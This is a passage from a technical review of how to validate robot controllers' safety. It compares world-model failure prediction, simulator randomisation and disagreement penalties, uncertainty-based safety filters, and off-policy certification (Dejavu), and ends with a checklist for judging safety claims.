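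The gains varied widely with the type of failure. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases, but hardly changed for overshooting or shaking. For tilted wrists it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms also rose, from 35% to 68%.

Leaving one type of alteration out of training also gave mixed results. The model still improved on weak grips and early releases when they were left out. On tilted wrists, it improved slightly in one group of tests, but in the other the share of failures scored as successes rose from 57.6% to 69.7%. Training on some types of failure may therefore not teach a model to recognise the rest.

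### Low optimism without discrimination

CureWM's training included no altered replays from LIBERO-10, a suite of longer tasks. The trained model scored almost every replay there as a failure, including 99.4% of the successes, so the low share of failures it scored as successes (2.5%) doesn't show that it could tell the two apart. Its AUROC was 0.493, no better than that of a program that always answered "failure".

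CureWM didn't cause this, since the released model already had a false alarm rate of 99.7%. Discounting may explain the low scores. The training target for a run that succeeds $n$ steps later is $0.99^n$, which falls below 0.5 after 69 steps, so a long task can get a low value even when it is going well. If so, a lower threshold would remove many false alarms, but the model's scores would still not separate good commands from bad ones, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

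For this reason, the share of failures scored as successes says little unless the false alarm rate or the AUROC appears beside it.

### Altered demonstrations and the controller's own failures

Xu and colleagues also compared altered demonstrations with the controller's own failures. They ran the released controller for 8,000 episodes and collected 238 failures, most of them on two of the ten tasks. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 altered demonstrations that failed. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same successful replays and the same amount of training.

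| Training data | Failures scored as successes | Average value of failures | Average value of successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With the controller's own failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the controller's own failures lowered the model's scores for failing and successful commands by similar amounts, so the model did not get much better at distinguishing the two.

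This is weak evidence against using a controller's own failures, because the test consisted entirely of altered demonstrations and so resembled one training set far more than the other. The comparison doesn't show which model would better recognise the controller's next failure, which is the more useful ability in a monitor for that controller.

The controller's failures also lacked a matching success. Only 69 of the 140 had a successful run from the same starting state, and even those runs differed from the failures from the first command onward. Engineers with a conventional simulator could create a match by restarting a failed run shortly before things go wrong and changing the commands until one version succeeds. This would apply the idea behind CureWM to mistakes the controller really makes, but Xu and colleagues did not try it.

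### Results on a robot arm

The hardware test used Ctrl-World, a world model that predicts video but does not output a value. Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether the final predicted image was closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure of the same case.

In the CureWM experiments, researchers altered 40 scripted demonstrations of a Franka arm moving a cup, and 107 of the 140 resulting replays failed. For training, they combined 90 of these failures and 24 successful replays with 31 unaltered runs. They trained a baseline model for the same number of steps on only the 31 unaltered runs. In two evaluations with 15 failures each, the baseline's prediction looked like a success in 27 of the 30 cases, compared with 10 for CureWM.

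Human judgement supports the improvement. Three people watched predicted videos from the first evaluation without knowing which model had produced each one. In the 15 failing cases, the majority saw a success in 8 videos from the model before either the baseline or CureWM training, and in none after CureWM training. The image comparison had counted 13 and 6 successes, so it overstates how often a model predicts success.

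The AUROC for detecting failures rose from 0.67 to 0.90. However, this calculation requires an image of how a successful run of the same case ended, which a robot in operation doesn't have. The figure measures the quality of the predictions but is little evidence of how well a monitor would work on the arm.

CureWM also learned from 145 different runs and the baseline from only 31, so part of the gain may come from the larger dataset. The gain didn't carry over to another task. Training on cup failures didn't help the arm pick up cubes, whereas training on cube failures helped slightly.

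### Whether the predicted failure is the right one

A world model can correctly predict that a run will fail but show the wrong kind of failure. If the real arm drops a cloth but the model shows it reaching for the wrong basket, engineers relying on the prediction would retrain the wrong skill.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by running five controllers on 20 tasks, both in the conventional simulator RoboTwin 2.0 and in seven world models. Two vision-language models judged whether each generated run succeeded, a person settled disagreements, and experts labelled the failures. The study also ran the simulator a second time to measure how much its results vary by chance.

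| Comparison with the simulator | Seven world models | Simulator run again |
|---|---|---|
| Reason: average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Stage: correlation across controllers in where they fail | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Boundary: correct direction of change when an object moves | 49% to 69% | 100% |
| Boundary: the same when an object is rotated | 26% to 59% | 95% |
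| Boundary: the same when an object changes size | 29% to 76% | 100% |

The reasons for failure were planning errors, such as choosing the wrong target, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The researchers also divided each task into steps, such as reaching, grasping and placing, to identify the stage at which it failed. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one controller failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of simulator runs and failed while placing it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, it failed at grasping in 6% of runs and at placing in 46%.

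Zhang and colleagues tested world models on 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes. In each pair, a controller's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

Across all models and pairs, 95% of the predictions understated the change. A model that did not respond to the change in the scene would understate it every time, so this looks like the same insensitivity as in the tests with different commands. These scenes lie near the boundary, where false safe labels are most likely.

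The seven models differ in how they were adapted and how they receive commands, so we can't tell from the results which part of a model causes the errors. RoboTwin is also a simulator and doesn't match reality exactly, so these figures measure how well one simulator reproduces another.

### Simulated failures and real video

Zhao and colleagues used a conventional simulator to supply the missing failures. They shifted or rotated successful grasps, or changed when the gripper closed, and recorded about 62,000 simulated runs. Nearly half of the segments they selected for training came from failed runs.

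Contact takes up little of an image. If the object and fingers cover 2% of the picture, they contribute only 2% of the terms in an ordinary average loss. The training method, WorldReforge, therefore adds an average over those regions alone:

$$L_{\text{region}} = \frac{\sum_{t,p} M_{t,p}\, e_{t,p}}{\sum_{t,p} M_{t,p}},$$

where $e_{t,p}$ is the squared prediction error at time $t$ and position $p$, and $M$ is close to 1 near the object and 0 elsewhere. Another loss trains the network to follow the same points on the object's surface from frame to frame.

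For Cosmos3 Nano, the new data alone reduced the object's position error from 9.07 to 6.81 pixels, and adding the two extra losses reduced it to 6.51, so most of the gain came from the data. DreamDojo's error rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, so the method doesn't help every model.

Failures could not replace successes in the training data. When half of the data showed a closed gripper touching an object without securing it, the error on such contacts was 18% lower than with training only on successful holds, but the error on securely held objects rose slightly.

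Although the additional training used no real video, Cosmos3 Nano also predicted real recordings better. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely images match, rose by 1.04 decibels on ordinary robot videos (roughly a fifth less squared pixel error) and by 0.68 decibels on videos of real failures (roughly a seventh less).

These gains show that simulated failures can improve predictions of real images, but not that the predicted outcomes are right. Most of each image is arm, table and background, so a predicted video can match nearly all of the real one and still show the cup in the gripper when it actually fell. Zhao and colleagues did not measure outcomes on the real videos or let a controller react to the predictions.

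### Checking outcomes against a simulator or a real robot

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, improved a world model without executing any failures. They altered the end points of recorded arm movements, used the world model to generate videos of the results, and had people mark visible defects, such as an object rising with a gripper that had missed it. They then trained a second model to predict these marks and used its scores to guide further training of the world model. In 160 altered cases, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48.1% to 6.3%.

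A plausible video can still predict the wrong outcome. A weak grip that holds may look as natural as one that slips, and only actually executing the grasp shows which would happen.

Li and colleagues compared generated outcomes with those in a simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, using commands recorded from four controllers. DreamTrue showed a success in 12 of the 144 runs that failed in the simulator, compared with 26 for Ctrl-World. Of the 97 runs DreamTrue showed as successes, 12% had failed. The controllers never reacted to the generated images, so this was not a closed-loop test. The comparison also didn't include a version of DreamTrue from before the defect training, so it can't show how much that training contributed.

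ProWorld compared its world model with a real robot, and its controllers reacted to the generated images. Wang and colleagues produced missed grasps in a conventional simulator by replaying successful movements with an offset. These simulated failures made up 10% of the data they used to adapt the world model to the real robot. Across 12 combinations of controller and task, the correlation between success rates in the world model and on the real robot was 0.93 without the failures and 0.95 with them.

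The fitted lines show the effect of the failures more clearly than the correlations do. With success rates in per cent, the line was $y = 0.76x + 18.41$ without the failures and $y = 0.82x + 10.53$ with them. By these fits, the generated success rate for a controller that always fails would drop from about 18% to about 11%. The failures therefore reduce the bias but don't eliminate it for the worst controllers, where it does the most harm.

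The correlation of 0.95 that Wang and colleagues reported for ProWorld was calculated differently from the 0.60 that the best model in WorldFailBench reached for success rates. Wang and colleagues pooled four tasks, so a model could score well partly by recognising which tasks are hard. Zhang and colleagues removed that advantage in WorldFailBench by correlating the controllers within each task and then averaging. ProWorld's correlation may also be higher because the model was adapted to the real robot and its tasks.

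### The circularity of learned failure data

Engineers can't trust the failures a world model generates until it has been trained on verified failures, which are the data they wanted the model to provide.

If the verified failures come from a conventional simulator, the world model also learns that simulator's errors. Failures on a same-type device avoid this problem but are scarce. Training the world model on its own unverified failures adds no information about the plant, and if some of them are wrong, it reinforces those errors.

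A small number of executed failures can improve many predictions, so the circularity is less severe than it sounds. Ninety such failures were enough to change the predictions for held-out cup runs. But the training did not transfer to cubes, and results varied across types of failure, which suggests that engineers will need verified examples for each task and each important type of failure.

Engineers can still use a world model to search for failures despite the circularity. They can run thousands of predicted rollouts and repeat the suspicious ones in a conventional simulator or on a same-type device, so a false alarm wastes only one replay. Because these models tend to miss failures, engineers should also replay some rollouts that the model predicted would succeed.

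A learned simulator can also work for comparing controllers, if real results on the same tasks have confirmed its ranking, and for making short predictions from a fresh real observation. The Latent Safety Filter used such predictions for the bag of sweets, and its training data included many spills.

A learned simulator's labels for runs are too inaccurate to use without a check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 command series fail, and a model has CureWM's best error rates on LIBERO-Goal. It would label 588 series safe, of which 30 (5%) would fail, and 412 unsafe, of which only 70 (17%) would fail. The 5% failure rate among series labelled safe is lower than the 10% from labelling everything safe, but a filter trained on these labels would still learn to accept 30 of the 100 failures.

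Learned simulators are also unreliable for estimating how often a controller fails or finding the conditions under which it starts to fail. A simulator that overestimates a hopeless controller's success rate by 11 percentage points can't establish a failure rate of one in 1,000, and the WorldFailBench models often got even the direction of a change wrong.

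## Correcting for the gap and deciding whether to deploy

Methods of correcting for the failures a simulator misses differ mainly in how many real runs they need. Whichever method engineers use, someone still has to decide whether the controller is safe enough to run on the plant.

### Wider safety margins

The easiest correction is to subtract a fixed allowance from every simulated margin, so that a run counts as safe only if its margin is at least as large as the allowance. For the simulated vehicle that stopped 1 m from the wall, the allowance must be 2.5 m to give the plant's correct label of −1.5 m.

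A fixed allowance works only if the error never exceeds a known size. In the braking example, the error grows with the square of the speed. The simulated vehicle stops from 20 m/s in 40 m and the plant in 50 m, so the allowance would have to be 10 m. That would reject many safe runs at low speed. An allowance also can't correct for an effect that the simulator leaves out. If glare prevents the controller from seeing the wall, the plant won't brake, however wide the simulated margin was.

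As and colleagues tried a similar correction when training a controller for a remote-controlled race car. The controller had a limit on its average safety cost per run, and they lowered this limit in simulation, in one case to zero. The real car's cost fell but still exceeded the original limit, partly because the training algorithm never found a controller that met the limit of zero. A lower limit also requires the same extra caution everywhere, including in situations that the simulator predicts well.

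### Randomised simulator parameters

In **domain randomisation**, engineers run the controller in many copies of the simulator, each with different values for friction, mass, delay and so on. They need a plausible range for each value but no new runs on real devices.

One way to label a case is to run it in every copy of the simulator and keep the worst margin. If the vehicle's deceleration ranges from 4 to 6 m/s² across the copies, the worst margin is −1.5 m and the case is labelled unsafe, which is correct for the real vehicle. If it ranges only from 4.6 to 5.4 m/s², the vehicle stops in time in every copy and the case is still wrongly labelled safe.

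When training a controller, engineers usually limit the average cost over all the copies instead of the highest cost. Suppose nine copies give a cost of 0 and the tenth gives 10. The average is 1, which meets a limit of 2, but a plant like the tenth copy would have a cost five times the limit.

Randomisation can fail even when every simulator is nearly right. In a simplified version of an example by As and colleagues, a controller chooses between two commands. The more rewarding one leads to an unsafe state with a probability of 55% in every simulator and 60% in reality. For the other command, the probability is 50% in every simulator and 55% in reality. If the limit is 55%, training will choose the first command, which is acceptable in every simulator but not in reality. Training often goes right up to the limit because caution reduces reward, so even a small simulator error in the wrong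 direction can lead to a breach.

A wider range doesn't always help. In a simulated version of the race car, As and colleagues widened the throttle setting's range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the controller still broke the limit in the test environment. That environment included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour, which the training simulator lacked at every throttle setting.

### Penalising disagreement among simulators

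SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, starts from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\xi}(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\xi$ denotes a simulator's settings and $C$ the expected safety cost, so the first term is the average simulated cost. In the second term, $D_{\xi}$ is the mismatch at each step, measured as the average distance the simulator's predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. The inner average covers the states and commands that occur when the controller runs in simulation. $L$ is the fastest rate at which the expected future cost can change with the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

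Small mismatches add up. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, an average mismatch of 0.01 can add almost 1 to the cost. $L$ is much larger beside a drop, because a slight change in position there can turn a safe run into a fall.

Nobody can calculate $D_{\xi}$ without real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators as a substitute. At every step of a simulated run, $n$ copies with different settings predict the next state from the same state and command. The algorithm adds up the variances of their predictions over the components $j$ of the state, such as position and speed, and adds the result to the cost:

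$$v(s,a) = \sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big), \qquad \tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a).$$

Suppose three simulated copies of the vehicle brake at 4, 5 and 6 m/s². After a tenth of a second of full braking from 10 m/s, they predict speeds of 9.6, 9.5 and 9.4 m/s. If the vehicle coasts, all three predict 10 m/s. The penalty therefore applies to hard braking but not to coasting, and the controller learns to avoid situations where it would need to brake hard.

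As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks in which the test environment differed from the training simulators in a way that training had not covered. On all six, SPiDR stayed within the safety limit and ordinary domain randomisation exceeded it. Eight copies were enough in the three tasks where they varied the number of copies, and the extra computing time was small.

Controllers trained only in simulation then ran on two real machines, a race car (five trials per controller) and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1 (ten trials per controller). The robot received a penalty whenever a joint came too close to the end of its range. SPiDR stayed within the limit on both machines. Ordinary randomisation stayed within it in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machines. On the car, SPiDR also did better at the task, because the other controllers drove faster and overshot the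 target.

These results on real hardware are encouraging, although the robot's cost measures joint positions, not accidents. Choosing $\lambda$ also requires some real data or good prior knowledge. To set it, As and colleagues start with a penalty about as large as the highest possible cost per step, then lower $\lambda$ in trials on the real machine until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the first value is large enough, even the first trial is safe, but engineers have to judge how large is enough from what they know about the simulator.

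### When every simulator omits the same effect

If all the copies brake at between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s², their predictions nearly match and the penalty is close to zero, even though the plant brakes at 4 m/s². A wider range of decelerations would fix this error. But if a loose cable sometimes stops the plant's brakes from responding, and no copy includes that fault, every copy will predict that the vehicle stops, regardless of the deceleration used.

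The mathematics has the same limitation. Under further assumptions, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst mismatch at a given step is at most

$$A\,v(s,a) + B\,\varepsilon + r(n).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are constants, $r(n)$ is a remainder that shrinks as the number of copies grows, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real machine may differ from the mixture of simulators. More copies don't reduce $\varepsilon$, and nobody can estimate it from the simulators alone. If the real machine can do something that has zero probability in every copy, the measure behind $\varepsilon$ is infinite and the bound is useless. The proof also assumes that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount, because a variance near zero would underestimate any mismatch. In their slides on SPiDR, As and colleagues fairly describe disagreement as "a good heuristic".

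SPiDR did meet the limit in the race-car simulation, even though every training copy lacked tyre forces. This is probably because tyre forces matter most in fast driving, where the copies also disagreed, so the penalty for disagreement discouraged fast driving. Engineers can't count on such an overlap, since a problem like a loose cable is as likely in slow driving as in fast driving.

### Parameters fitted to real runs

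With some recordings from the plant, engineers can replay the recorded commands in the simulator and adjust its settings until the simulated movement matches the real one:

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \big\lVert s_t^{\text{real}} - s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) \big\rVert^2.$$

A few runs can be enough for a simple setting, such as the plant's deceleration, which the log of a single crash determines.

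Fitting assumes that the simulator's structure is right and only its parameter values are wrong. If the simulator omits an effect, the fit may compensate by distorting another parameter. Suppose another vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, but the simulator has no delay. If engineers fit the simulator to a recorded stop of 12 m from 10 m/s, they get a deceleration of 4.17 m/s².

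| Starting speed | Real stopping distance | Fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.5 m | 3.0 m |
| 10 m/s | 12 m | 12 m |
| 20 m/s | 44 m | 48 m |

The fit is perfect at the recorded speed, too cautious at high speed and unsafe at low speed. At 5 m/s with the wall 3.2 m away, the simulator would label a crash as safe. Engineers can detect this error by checking the fit on runs at other speeds.

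Some recordings can't determine a setting. The force needed to slide a box at constant speed depends on its mass multiplied by the friction coefficient, so a 1 kg box with a coefficient of 0.4 takes the same force to slide as a 2 kg box with 0.2. The difference appears only when the arm lifts the box. Gentle, successful runs also contain little information about skidding or slipping, which are the events that matter for safety. Two units of the same model can respond differently, so a fit to a same-type device needs a check on the plant itself.

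### A filter that avoids uncertain regions

Refitting can continue while the controller learns. Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), uses a simulator learned from recorded runs and restricts the controller to situations that the recordings cover well. It needs some initial data and a definition of failure, but no equations of motion.

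The learned simulator is a set of neural networks that each predict the next state. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. A state and command belong to the trusted region if the state is safe and the prediction is certain enough:

$$\mathcal{T} = \big\{(s,a) : s \text{ is safe and } \mathbb{H}(\hat{s}') \le \eta\big\}.$$

The entropy $\mathbb{H}$ measures the uncertainty of the predicted next state $\hat{s}'$, and $\eta$ is a threshold.

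For each state, the filter draws a straight boundary through the range of possible commands. If the controller's command is on the wrong side, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one:

$$a_{\text{filtered}} = \arg\min_a \lVert a - \pi(s)\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\top}a \ge b.$$

A second network learns where to put the boundary, defined by $w$ and $b$, by trial and error in the learned simulator. It receives a reward of 1 for every step inside the trusted region. Leaving the region, whether because of a failure or an uncertain prediction, gives a reward of $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and ends the run. A small extra penalty discourages boundaries that forbid more than necessary.

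The work proceeds in rounds:

1. Fit the learned simulator to all the data recorded so far.
2. Train the filter in that simulator until it passes a test there.
3. Train the controller with the filter switched on, partly in the learned simulator and partly in the actual environment.
4. Add the new recordings and begin again. More data make more predictions certain, so the trusted region grows and the next filter can permit more.

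Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In one, a cart had to reach a goal while balancing a pole. In the other, a two-legged walker had to move as fast as possible without tipping over. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three rival methods, and at most one failure in the cart task.

The method performed better than the two other methods designed for safety on the cart task, and about as well as the better of them on the walker task. A third method, which did not account for safety, scored highest on both. The trusted region spread towards the goal in the cart task but grew less in the walker task, where performance also stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues name slow exploration of high-dimensional systems as a limitation. The cart's state has four numbers and the walker's has 17, but a controller that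 reads camera images works in a much larger space.

Eisele and colleagues normally train the filter more often from states in earlier simulated runs that left the trusted region. When they replaced these with ordinary starting states, failures increased.

The "actual environment" in both tasks was a conventional simulator, so there is no evidence yet from a physical machine. The networks could also agree and still be wrong. For example, if a vehicle's brakes weaken when hot, but the recordings contain only cool brakes and no temperature reading, nothing in the data would make the predictions uncertain. Disagreement among these networks is still a better warning than disagreement among hand-set simulators, because the networks' disagreement depends on recorded data.

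### Simulated labels corrected with a paired sample

If engineers repeat a random sample of the simulated cases on the plant, they can correct the simulated failure rate without knowing what causes the errors. Let $f$ be 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run, with $N$ simulated cases and $n$ paired ones:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_{\text{sim}}(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f_{\text{real}}(x_j) - f_{\text{sim}}(x_j)\big).$$

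Suppose 2% of 10,000 simulated runs fail. In 200 paired cases, the simulator predicts four failures but the plant has ten. The correction is $6/200$, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 5%.

The benefit depends on how often the simulator's labels match the real ones. If the simulator missed seven of the ten real failures and raised one false alarm, the corrected failure rate would be roughly 5% ± 2.8 points (95% range), hardly better than the ± 3.0 points from the 200 real runs alone. If it missed only two failures and raised no false alarms, the rate would be about 3% ± 1.4 points, compared with ± 2.4 from the real runs alone. The corrected rate is unbiased even with a poor simulator, but such a simulator saves few real runs.

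The method assumes that the paired cases are a random sample of the simulated cases, and that the simulated cases represent ordinary operation. It corrects the average, not individual labels, so engineers learn that about 3% more of the cases are unsafe but not which ones. To correct labels, they need to estimate the error separately for each kind of case, such as heavy loads or wet floors, with enough paired runs of each. The method does not correct for failures too rare to appear in the paired sample.

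### Testing a candidate on the current controller's runs

Paired runs put an untested controller on the plant. If another controller already works there safely, engineers can first use that controller's recorded runs to test the new one. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents a method for this called Dejavu. The new controller trains in simulation and sends no commands to the plant until it passes this test.

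The method requires the current controller $\pi$ to choose its commands at random with known probabilities. Each recorded run gets more weight if the candidate $\tilde{\pi}$ would have been more likely to issue the same commands:

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde{\pi}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}, \qquad X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \min(\rho_{0:t},\ \rho_{\max})\, c_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $H$ is the length of the recording, and $\rho_{\max}$ caps the weight. If the current controller accelerates hard 10% of the time in some state and the candidate would 20% of the time, a violation after that command counts double. The plant responds to a given command in the same way whichever controller sent it, so its behaviour cancels out of the ratio. The simulator's accuracy therefore doesn't affect whether the test is valid.

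The average of $X$ estimates the candidate's real cost, but engineers need an upper limit on it. Dejavu divides each $X$ by its largest possible value $w$ to get a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, then calculates, starting from $K_0 = 1$,

$$K_n(m) = K_{n-1}(m)\,\big[1 + \lambda_n\,(m - Y_n)\big].$$

$K$ behaves like the capital of a gambler who bets that the true average is below $m$. Engineers have to fix the stake $\lambda_n$ before run $n$. If the true average is $m$, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Engineers can therefore rule out $m$ once the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. The upper limit $U_n$ is $w$ times the lowest value of $m$ they can rule out. This limit is **anytime-valid**, which means engineers can check it after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit loses its guarantee if they do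 that.

The candidate may replace the current controller if

$$U_n + \frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \le \ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the cost limit, $c_{\max}$ the highest cost per step, and the fraction allows for costs after the recording ends.

Engineers will want to replace controllers repeatedly, and each test could wrongly approve an unsafe controller, meaning one whose expected discounted cost exceeds $\ell$. Dejavu divides a fixed total risk of this error among all future tests. In the experiments this total was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the chance that the initial controller was unsafe, so the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller was at most 10%.

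The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The cost per step has a known maximum.
- The weights never exceed $\rho_{\max}$.
- Nobody has trained or chosen the candidate using production data or test results from the current controller.
- The initial controller is safe.
- The runs are independent, start from the same distribution of conditions, and come from a plant that doesn't change over time.

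### Results of the Dejavu tests

Tangri and Calliess used three simulated benchmarks. In each, another simulation with different settings served as "production", so the study contains no data from a physical machine.

| Benchmark | A step costs 1 when | Difference in "production" | Weight kept after capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | a running robot exceeds 3.21 m/s | motors respond 10–30% more strongly | 80% |
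| PointGoal | a robot is in a hazard zone or by a wall | stronger motors, delayed by one step | 92% |
| IcyLake | an agent is on an icy tile | moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 98% |

In 20 training runs per benchmark, Dejavu kept within its permitted rate of unsafe deployments and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe, SPiDR and HCPI. SPiDR used no production data for training but needed trial runs to set $\lambda$. HCPI, an earlier testing method, hardly improved on the initial controller. A method that learned directly in production earned the most reward but often deployed unsafe controllers. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% limit, since even 20 runs without an unsafe deployment would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%.

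Some entries in the last column of the table are below 100%, which means that some weights exceeded the cap. Capping them lowers the estimated cost and makes the test too lenient. On HalfCheetahVelocity, losing 20% of the weight at every step could in theory leave a cost of 20 out of the estimate, when the limit was 5. The real effect is probably much smaller, because this worst case requires all the lost weight to fall on violations. Strictly speaking, the guarantee still did not apply to these experiments.

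Dejavu also needs many runs. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, a HalfCheetahVelocity candidate with a true cost of 4 would need at least 2,100 recorded runs on average to pass its first test. At 100 seconds per run, that would take a single machine about two and a half days. A candidate with a true cost of 3 would need at least half as many runs. A better simulator helps only indirectly, by producing candidates whose costs are further below the limit.

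They considered reducing the number by predicting the costs with a model trained in simulation and correcting the predictions with the real runs, much as in the paired method. They decided against it because the corrected values can vary over a range three times as wide, which makes the upper limit harder to lower.

### Keeping training and certification data apart

The failures in the current controller's production data are the most relevant training data available, but nobody may use that data to train or choose the candidate. A candidate trained to avoid those failures will look safer on the same recordings than it really is.

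Choosing among candidates has a similar effect. Suppose engineers test 20 unsafe candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one will pass is 64%.

Indirect use also breaks the condition. This happens when engineers fit the simulator to the current controller's runs and then train the candidate in it, change the reward after watching a recorded crash, or adjust the next candidate after seeing why the last one failed the test.

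They can still learn from failures if they keep the data separate:

- Divide the runs at random before anyone examines them, and use one part for training and the other for certification. HCPI used a fifth for training.
- Train on failures from a same-type device and certify on runs from the plant.
- Train on runs from earlier controllers. Dejavu allows this, because each deployment starts a new set of certification runs.
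- Train on everything available, then freeze the candidate and collect new runs to test it.

After a serious accident, the last option is usually the only responsible one, because nobody should leave a known fault in place to protect a test set. The old recordings then become training data, and certification starts over.

When failures are rare, dividing the data can leave one part with very few of them. If a plant has had six failures in a year, a random fifth of its runs will contain about one. This is a good reason to provoke failures in simulators and on test units, and to reserve the plant's own runs for certification.

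### Clean trial runs

The simplest evidence comes from running the finished controller on the plant and counting failures. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time at 100 seconds per run |
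|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 8 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 35 days |

If the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%, a machine that completes 864 runs a day could still fail eight or nine times a day. As and colleagues gave each controller ten trials on the walking robot, and ten trials without a failure would give an upper limit of 26%.

The calculation requires independent runs under the conditions the plant will meet in service. Three hundred runs from the same starting position are closer to one test repeated 300 times than to 300 independent tests. Engineers also have to fix the number of runs in advance and keep the controller unchanged. If the controller fails in run 150 and they retrain it, they have to restart the count. If they leave it unchanged and finish the 300 runs with one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about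 1.6%.

Simulated runs can't replace these trials, even if none of them fail. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. A million simulated runs without a failure bring the first number close to zero. But if engineers have repeated only 100 of those runs on the plant, also without a failure, the second number could still be as high as about 3%.

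### A checklist for judging a safety claim

1. **What counts as a failure?** A limit on the average cost permits occasional bad runs. A limit on joint angles or speed may have only a loose connection to injuries and damage.
2. **What kind of evidence supports the claim?** Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. For a proof, check whether its assumptions held in the tests. For a statistical limit, check how the developers chose the cases. Without either, the claim covers only what happened in the trials.
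3. **Which system did the developers test?** The answer should give the versions of the controller, filter and firmware, the alarm threshold, and the physical unit.
4. **Did they repeat simulated passes on a real machine?** If they repeated only simulated failures, nobody knows how many real failures the simulator misses.
5. **What does the simulator leave out?** Agreement among several simulators is evidence only about effects that at least one of them includes.
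6. **Which data did they use for training, fitting and tuning?** None of it should appear in the final test, and neither should near-copies of it.
7. **How many independent real runs did they make, and how many failed?** The count should include earlier attempts and runs that an operator stopped. With no failures, divide 3 by the number of runs.
8. **Do the tests match the intended use?** Compare loads, speeds, lighting, floors and the behaviour of people nearby.
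9. **What happens after an alarm?** A monitor with excellent detection scores is little use if the backup can't stop the machine in time.
10. **When does the approval expire?** Retraining, repairs, wear, new firmware or a new site can each invalidate the evidence, so someone has to be responsible for noticing the change and repeating the tests.
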